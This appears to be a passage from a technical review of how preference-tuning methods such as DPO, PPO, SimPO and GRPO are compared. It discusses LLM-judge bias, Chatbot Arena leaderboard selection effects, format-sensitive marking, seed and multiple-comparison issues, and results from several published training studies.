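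A more serious concern is that judges may not reward the qualities developers care about. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' preferences with a large collection of standardised tests and found no correlation with more concrete measures of alignment. In experiments by Lai and colleagues (2026), even judges that chose the right response often did so for the wrong reasons, which may be one reason for the mismatch.

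Human votes avoid some of these problems, but a leaderboard can still mislead if developers choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

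Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues checked the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them even though the gap was within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version Arena visitors like best.

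Developers can also train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Companies whose models appear in more battles collect more of this data, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on their view of the leaderboard's policies.

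The sceptical essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. The evidence on length and Arena data supports part of this view, but persuasiveness can't explain the whole ranking, because many visitors ask questions whose answers they can check.

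### Checkable answers and format rules

Programs mark tests with checkable answers, so the scores don't depend on anyone's preferences. The scores are easy to reproduce and hard to raise by making answers longer or more appealing. Policies trained with automatic checkers have an advantage on these tests because they were trained on the same kind of task, scored in the same way.

A model's final answer doesn't show whether its reasoning was sound, whether its explanation would help a student, or whether it would refuse a dangerous request. Training on verifiable rewards, for example, raised Tülu 3's mathematics score but lowered its average on safety tests, a drop that a comparison based only on mathematics would have missed.

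Checkers also test whether the model writes its answer in a form they can read. Suppose a checker requires the final number on its own line, and a model solves 70% of the problems but follows this rule only 80% of the time. If the two are independent, the model scores 56%. Training on the checker's verdicts then teaches it to follow the rule every time, which raises its score to 70% even though it solves no more problems than before.

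This matters when the rival method never trained on the rule. A DPO policy that solves 75% of the problems and follows the rule 80% of the time would score 60% and lose to the policy trained on the checker. Small gains are especially hard to interpret. A rise from 84.3% to 87.6%, the size of Tülu 3's gain in mathematics, could occur without any new ability if the checker had previously failed to read 4% of the correct answers. There is no evidence that this happened to Tülu 3, but we can't rule it out from the score alone.

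Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting how often each policy follows the format, then marking the answers again with a more lenient program or by hand. They can also give every policy a few examples of the format before the test. Following instructions is a real ability, so a strict score is still useful to a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed form, but it shouldn't count as a score for mathematics.

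### The circularity problem

When a policy is both trained and evaluated on comparisons, the evaluation can share the biases of the training data. If the annotators who supplied the training data and the judges who supply the win rate both overrate long answers, training makes the answers longer and the win rate goes up. Suppose two policies give equally good answers, but one writes more, and the judges' bias adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. That policy wins about 60% of the comparisons. Collecting more votes reduces the sampling error in this figure but doesn't remove the bias.

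Other frameworks have the same circularity, as when a policy is trained with one checker and tested with a similar one. Circularity can also affect the evidence for a yardstick. Dubois and colleagues defend length control partly by citing its high correlation with Chatbot Arena, but human votes there also favour long answers. The correlation is good evidence that AlpacaEval predicts those votes, but not that the votes reflect quality.

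One remedy is to use several yardsticks and report them separately. If a policy gains ten points in its ordinary win rate but none in its length-controlled win rate or its accuracy on checkable answers, style is the likely cause. If it gains on all three, that explanation is much weaker. Averaging the yardsticks would hide this difference, and the choice of weights would partly decide which framework wins. However, having more yardsticks makes it easier for developers to publish only the flattering results. The yardsticks may also all miss some qualities, such as whether advice still looks good a month later.

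Another remedy is a held-out judge, which plays no part in training the policy or choosing its checkpoints. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward model filled this role and revealed declines that the proxy's score didn't show. A held-out judge works well when its errors differ from those of the training signal. For example, if only the training judge overrates lists, adding lists will not raise the final score. But language models learn from similar text, and reward models inherit biases from the models they are built on, so a judge from another company may share the same faults. Experts with enough time to check each answer are more independent, but they are expensive and also have preferences about style.

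A judge also stops being held out once developers use its verdicts to make choices. A company that tests 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes the best has optimised for the leaderboard, even if it never trained on the votes. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few versions at a time, such as three.

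## Training runs that compare rival objectives

A benchmark score or win rate can show that one trained policy is better than another, but not why. If a PPO policy beats a DPO policy, the cause could be the objective, the data, the tuning or luck. To separate these causes, researchers train policies that differ in only one respect.

### What a fair comparison controls

Rival methods can easily start from the same base model and use the same preference labels. Other training conditions are harder to equalize, because the methods need different components and every simple rule for equal treatment leaves something out.

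| What to control | Simple rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Same starting checkpoint | One method may gain more from an extra round of supervised training |
| Preference data | Same labelled pairs | PPO also learns from responses that the policy samples |
| Prompts | Same prompts | PPO can use extra prompts that nobody has labelled |
| Compute | Same processor time | The cheaper method gets more updates or more tuning runs |
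| KL divergence | Same distance from the reference policy | Methods can peak at different distances |
| Learning rate and β | Same values | One value can have different effects in two methods |
| Random seeds | Same number of repeated runs | Some methods vary more between runs and need more of them |

The penalty strength β shows how equal settings can be unfair. DPO multiplies β by the log-probability ratio of a whole response. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, multiplies it by the average log-probability per token and also asks for a margin γ:

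$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each, the reference policy finds them equally likely, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred one to 20 above the other's. With β = 0.1, DPO measures a gap of 2, and the pair's weight in further updates has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. SimPO measures a gap of only 0.02. With γ = 0.5, the pair's weight is still 0.62, almost the same as at the start.

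A fairer rule is to tune every method with equal care. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how much tuning can matter. They used PPO to train the 34-billion-parameter coding model Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems. Given five attempts at each introductory problem, their baseline version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, solved 18.0%, far below the 38.6% of the supervised model it started from. Standardising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised the score to 44.4%. An iterative form of DPO scored 34.2%, so the tuning of PPO determined which method scored higher.

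Results also depend on the random seed, which determines the order of the training data and the responses that the policy samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be luck.

Comparing many methods creates more chances for a lucky result. Suppose 19 variants are exactly as good as DPO, and researchers test each one against it at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.26% here. This prevents most false findings but makes real improvements harder to detect without more seeds.

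### DPO against PPO

In 2024, DPO produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, but the best-known chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues investigated why. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons labelled for both helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response in each pair as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models then scored the trained policies, measuring helpfulness relative to an existing model.

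| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
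| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra supervised training | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The data account for nearly all of DPO's safety deficit. The base model had been trained on different text from the SafeRLHF responses, and extra supervised training on those responses reduced the mismatch. In the iterative version, the policy generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained the policy on them. This eliminated the safety gap, but the policy remained much less helpful than the PPO policies. DPO also produced a helpful policy (the row with a helpfulness of 2.46), but that policy gave more unsafe answers.

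For general conversation, Xu and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons, preferred DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. Training on fresh responses, as iterative DPO does, again narrowed the gap, to 36% for PPO against 28% for iterative DPO.

The differences were largest in programming, where test cases determined which programs were correct. On CodeContest, a set of competition problems, each model could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit 10. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO solved none and often produced meaningless code. PPO did not help every model. On the introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after supervised training alone.

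DPO still did poorly in these tests with nearly perfect labels, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the labels. But the preference pairs may also have contributed. For APPS, the researchers sampled five programs per problem, and if none was correct, they used a solution from the data set as the preferred response. On the hardest problems, DPO therefore often trained on programs that the policy would not have generated.

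Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap in a broader test. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on five preference data sets, reducing the larger sets to 60,908 comparisons each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same data set. Each score below is an average across six categories of tests.

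| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead | PPO's lead in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

PPO led on every data set, by 0.7 points on average, and the researchers report that this lead is statistically significant. A paired test on the five pairs of averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. The results by category are less consistent. In safety, PPO led by 2.3 points on average, but it trailed by 0.2 points when the Chatbot Arena data are excluded. PPO also gained 2.9 points in coding and lost 2.5 in truthfulness.

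The choice of data affected scores more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's scores in the table vary by 6.3 points across datasets, while PPO's average lead over DPO is 0.7 points. The way labels were calculated could matter as much as the algorithm. UltraFeedback rates each response on several qualities and also gives an overall score. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain the same size as PPO's average lead.

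PPO can also use resources that DPO cannot. A reward model with 70 billion parameters raised the PPO policy's average from 62.2 to 62.8. When Ivison and colleagues combined that reward model with unlabelled prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, up from 46% for the supervised model. A developer choosing a method would want a comparison to include such prompts, but a researcher trying to isolate the effect of the objective would not.

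The researchers repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They write in one sentence that DPO did better with this model, but in their published averages DPO scored 64.1, below PPO at 64.9 and PPO with the larger reward model at 65.8. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the run with the larger reward model reduced its average to 58.9, so a poor choice of prompts lowered the score by far more than PPO had raised it.

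### Online and offline training with the same loss

DPO and PPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed by using IPO's squared loss for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on a fixed set of response pairs. The online version sampled pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same fixed set chose the winner, so online training used no additional human judgements.

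The experiment used four data sets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. A separate "gold" preference model measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent. Plots of win rate against KL divergence compared how high a win rate each method reached at a given divergence.

Online training gave better results than offline training at most distances from the reference policy, and its best result was higher on all four data sets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one set for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the result. However, they did not equalise compute, and online training needs more.

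Since the loss was the same, the gap must come from the sampling. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why sampling matters:

- Online training might cover a wider variety of responses. This did not convincingly explain the gap.
- The fixed data might contain too many poor responses. Better responses alone did not close the gap either.
- Offline policies might be worse at telling good responses from bad. They were in fact better at this than the online policies, but wrote worse responses.
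- Larger policies, or a loss that doesn't contrast two responses, might remove the difference. It persisted with both.

Fixed data did help when it was close to what the starting policy would write. The first steps of online training provide similar data. This finding fits Xu and colleagues' results with iterative DPO, and the experiments in which Swamy and colleagues improved a DPO policy by training it on its own scored responses. Much of PPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from fresh samples rather than from its objective. The experiments by Tang and colleagues did not include PPO or the strongest models of the time, so they can't show whether PPO's objective adds anything once both methods use fresh samples.

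### A sweep over 3,500 runs

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports testing 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs, although its results list 18. Each run trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters either to summarise Reddit posts or to give helpful and harmless answers. For each algorithm, the researchers tried three values for each of three settings, giving 27 combinations per task.

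The table shows how often selected policies beat the supervised model, according to a 7-billion-parameter judge model. REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE with a baseline compares each reward with an expected value. Best-of-N cloning trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
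| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both tasks. The researchers also count IPO among the consistent leaders, but its result on the second task was close to an even split. The study used online DPO, so DPO's strong result is not evidence for the usual offline method. It is, however, consistent with the finding that fresh samples matter.

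Each win rate comes from only 200 prompts, so two policies near 70% need to differ by about 9 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. GRPO's lead on summaries reaches that margin over PPO but not over DPO. The judge adds uncertainty because its accuracy was only about 70%. If its mistakes were random, they would turn a true win rate of 70% into a measured 58% and shrink every measured difference between policies by more than half.

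The equal tuning budget may also have been unfair to PPO. Spangher and colleagues varied its learning rate, KL penalty and sampling temperature, but not the batch size or the standardisation of advantages, which made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' coding tests. Many algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate in the planned range, so a lower one might have changed the ranking. The best KL penalty depended on the reward. For DPO on summaries, it was 0.05 with a rule based on word overlap and length, but 0.3 with a learned reward model.

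### SimPO from last to first

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, describes roughly 240 training runs in a single code base, so that differences between programs could not affect the results. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems from GSM8K, using preference pairs made from the models' own solutions. Li then tested the models on 1,319 other problems from the same benchmark.

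The first four columns of results use strict marking, which requires the answer in a fixed format. The last column uses lenient marking, which looks for a number anywhere in the response. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, rather than from pairs of responses. The GRPO results are for a version that calculates its loss token by token.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
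|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

Under strict marking, SimPO moves from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings from small models don't predict those from larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model instead of all its weights. Li checked whether LoRA caused the reversal by training the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found almost no difference. Full training at 7 billion parameters was too expensive, so the check is incomplete.

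Answer format explains much of the reversal. Under lenient marking at 7 billion parameters, DPO comes first of the five methods and SimPO comes fourth. SimPO probably scores lower under lenient marking than under strict marking because lenient marking can pick the wrong number from a response. But a result that depends so heavily on the marking rule is weak evidence that SimPO teaches larger models more mathematics. SimPO's 2.0-point lead over DPO under strict marking is also within the uncertainty of a test with 1,319 problems.

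The results at 3 billion parameters are even more sensitive to format. Before training, the model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking. In the original runs, the lenient score fell to 44.3% after supervised training, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. Li estimates that model size accounts for about 50 points and the choice of loss for about 1, but those 50 points include both this jump in readable answers and the larger models' greater ability before training.

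Shared settings may have worsened SimPO's results. Li used β = 0.1 for DPO, IPO and SimPO, with a SimPO margin of γ = 0.5. Reaching that margin would require the average log-probability per token to be 5 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, so its tokens would typically need to be about 150 times as probable. SimPO would therefore keep giving almost equal weight to every pair, including those the policy had already learned. Tuning β and γ for each model size would show how much of SimPO's poor result at small sizes comes from these values.

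GRPO had the best result at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO, but used about eight times as much processor time. Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models, so SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters doesn't mean it beat online reinforcement learning.

### Twenty variants and five seeds

Li also compared ordinary DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. After a Bonferroni correction, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

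The best variant was ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference policy. It averaged 53.9%, against 49.8% for DPO. The difference has a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant at the usual 5% threshold for a single test but not at the threshold of 0.0026 corrected for multiple tests. It is also not significant under a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings.

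This doesn't show that ORPO and DPO are equally good. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's lead. With five seeds and this much variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but with DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, the chance is closer to 10%, even without the correction. The experiment can rule out very large gains from most variants, but not modest ones. A new experiment with only DPO and ORPO and many more seeds would test the most promising result without correcting for 18 other comparisons.

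Li discovered that the code did not pass the seed to the program that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds could be identical. After fixing this, Li repeated five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. DPO's score fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking of the methods did not change. The 7-billion-parameter results still come from the earlier runs and are effectively single runs. In the test of 20 methods, 12 had exactly the same final loss with all five seeds, as identical runs would. But identical runs should also give identical answers, and the published accuracies of all 20 methods vary between seeds, so it is unclear how many independent runs the significance tests used.

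The methods scored almost the same on tests other than GSM8K. Scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter models spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but only 0.54 points on MATH (a set of competition problems) and 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. Li interprets the different ranking on MATH as another reversal, but each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking could be due to chance.

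The study is a single-author preprint covering one model family and one kind of training problem. It is still a useful check on papers that introduce a new loss and report a gain of a few points from one run. Li puts the cost of the whole project at about $705, so researchers with small budgets could repeat the comparison with more seeds.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

The methods' rankings can also depend on whether the test resembles the training data. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B on one domain and tested them on another. The largest shift was from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary. The table shows Llama's win rates after supervised and preference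 training on Reddit data alone.

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain and that GRPO avoids this. But DPO, PPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news articles. A small gap between the Reddit and news scores is a good sign only if both scores are high. DPO's gap is large because it did so much better on Reddit posts, which is not a disadvantage. PPO's gap is negative partly because of a failure in training. The model's win rate on Reddit posts fell from 59.6% before PPO to 44.3% after it.

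Adapting the training data to the new domain helped more than changing the objective. The researchers had a larger model write news summaries, treated them as preferred to the original reference summaries, and trained on the pairs. Win rates on news articles then rose to between 78.5% and 83.4% for supervised training, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO, with supervised training the best of the five. The same procedure with Reddit posts raised DPO's win rate on news articles only from 58.1% to 62.9%, so most of the gain came from training on news articles rather than from the larger model's better writing.

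However, the test favours this procedure, because the policy was trained to prefer the larger model's summaries to reference summaries, and the judge then compared the policy's summaries with reference summaries. The results might be less impressive against a different baseline.

The gain also came with less variety among the summaries. The researchers measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and calculating one minus their average similarity in meaning. The value was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With the synthetic news data, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the offline methods, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Many summaries followed the larger model's template, beginning with "The article discusses". This sameness doesn't lower a win rate, because the judge evaluates only one of the policy's summaries at a time.

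The other tasks gave different rankings. When models trained on engineering questions answered cooking questions, the objectives differed little. In the safety test, models were trained on prompts about cybercrime and tested on prompts about violence. Without synthetic data or a separate supervised stage, Olmo gave safe answers to 76.5% of the violence prompts after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. After supervised training on synthetic data, it gave safe answers to 95.6%, but adding DPO lowered this to 63.1%, a drop that a developer could not have predicted from the summarisation results. KTO and ORPO did not cause such a drop, nor did DPO with Llama.

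### Rubrics, checkers and learned rewards

Researchers can also keep the training algorithm fixed and change the signal. GRPO is convenient for this because it standardises the rewards within each group of responses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where A is the advantage that determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability. This removes the arbitrary offset and scale of a reward model's scores, but it doesn't make different signals equivalent. The table shows possible rewards for four responses to one prompt.

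| Signal | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Rubric | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.61, −0.23, −0.23, −1.15 |
| Checker, one response passes | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Checker, none passes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Small differences between the reward model's scores affect training about as strongly as the rubric's much larger differences. If those small differences are noise, GRPO amplifies that noise. The checker provides no training signal when every response fails, so policies trained with it may learn from fewer examples than policies trained with a reward model or a rubric, even on identical prompts.

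This may explain part of Li's GRPO result. GRPO scored slightly below DPO with the smallest model but 8.9 points above it with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO sampled four responses per problem. Before training, the smallest model solved about 20% of the test problems and the larger one about 31%. If every problem were equally hard, all four responses would fail for 42% of problems with the smallest model and 22% with the larger one. Li likewise suggests that the larger model produced enough correct solutions to learn from. But GRPO and DPO differed in both their signal and their use of fresh samples, so the lead can't be credited to either alone.

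In their programming experiments, Xu and colleagues instead kept the training signal the same and varied the algorithm. Test cases supplied both the rewards for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO, and PPO did much better. A checker's verdicts can therefore be very useful with one training method and harmful with another. To find out whether a checker is a better signal than a reward model, researchers would have to train on each signal separately with the same algorithm, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second algorithm.

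Rubrics are also hard to compare fairly with reward models, because the model that grades responses against a rubric may be much more capable than a typical reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) largely avoids this problem by comparing rubric grading with a language model's single overall rating, using GRPO in both cases. Rubrics led to better results on medical questions. This supports breaking a judgement into separate criteria, but the comparison doesn't test rubrics against a reward model trained on human preferences.

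*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025) compares checklist training with other methods. Checklist training turns each instruction into a list of requirements and uses a language model, together with programs where possible, to check whether responses meet them. It was the only method compared that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. This result is useful to a developer choosing between existing tools, but it doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the checklist or from the model that applies it.

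Four training runs per seed could show whether the improvement comes from the checklist's structure or from a stronger grader. One small and one large model would each grade the same responses, once with a checklist and once with an overall score. If the checklist helped with both graders, its structure would explain the improvement. If only the larger grader helped, a stronger reward model might work just as well as a checklist. The tests would need to include open-ended requests as well as instructions with explicit requirements, to avoid favouring the policy trained with the checklist.
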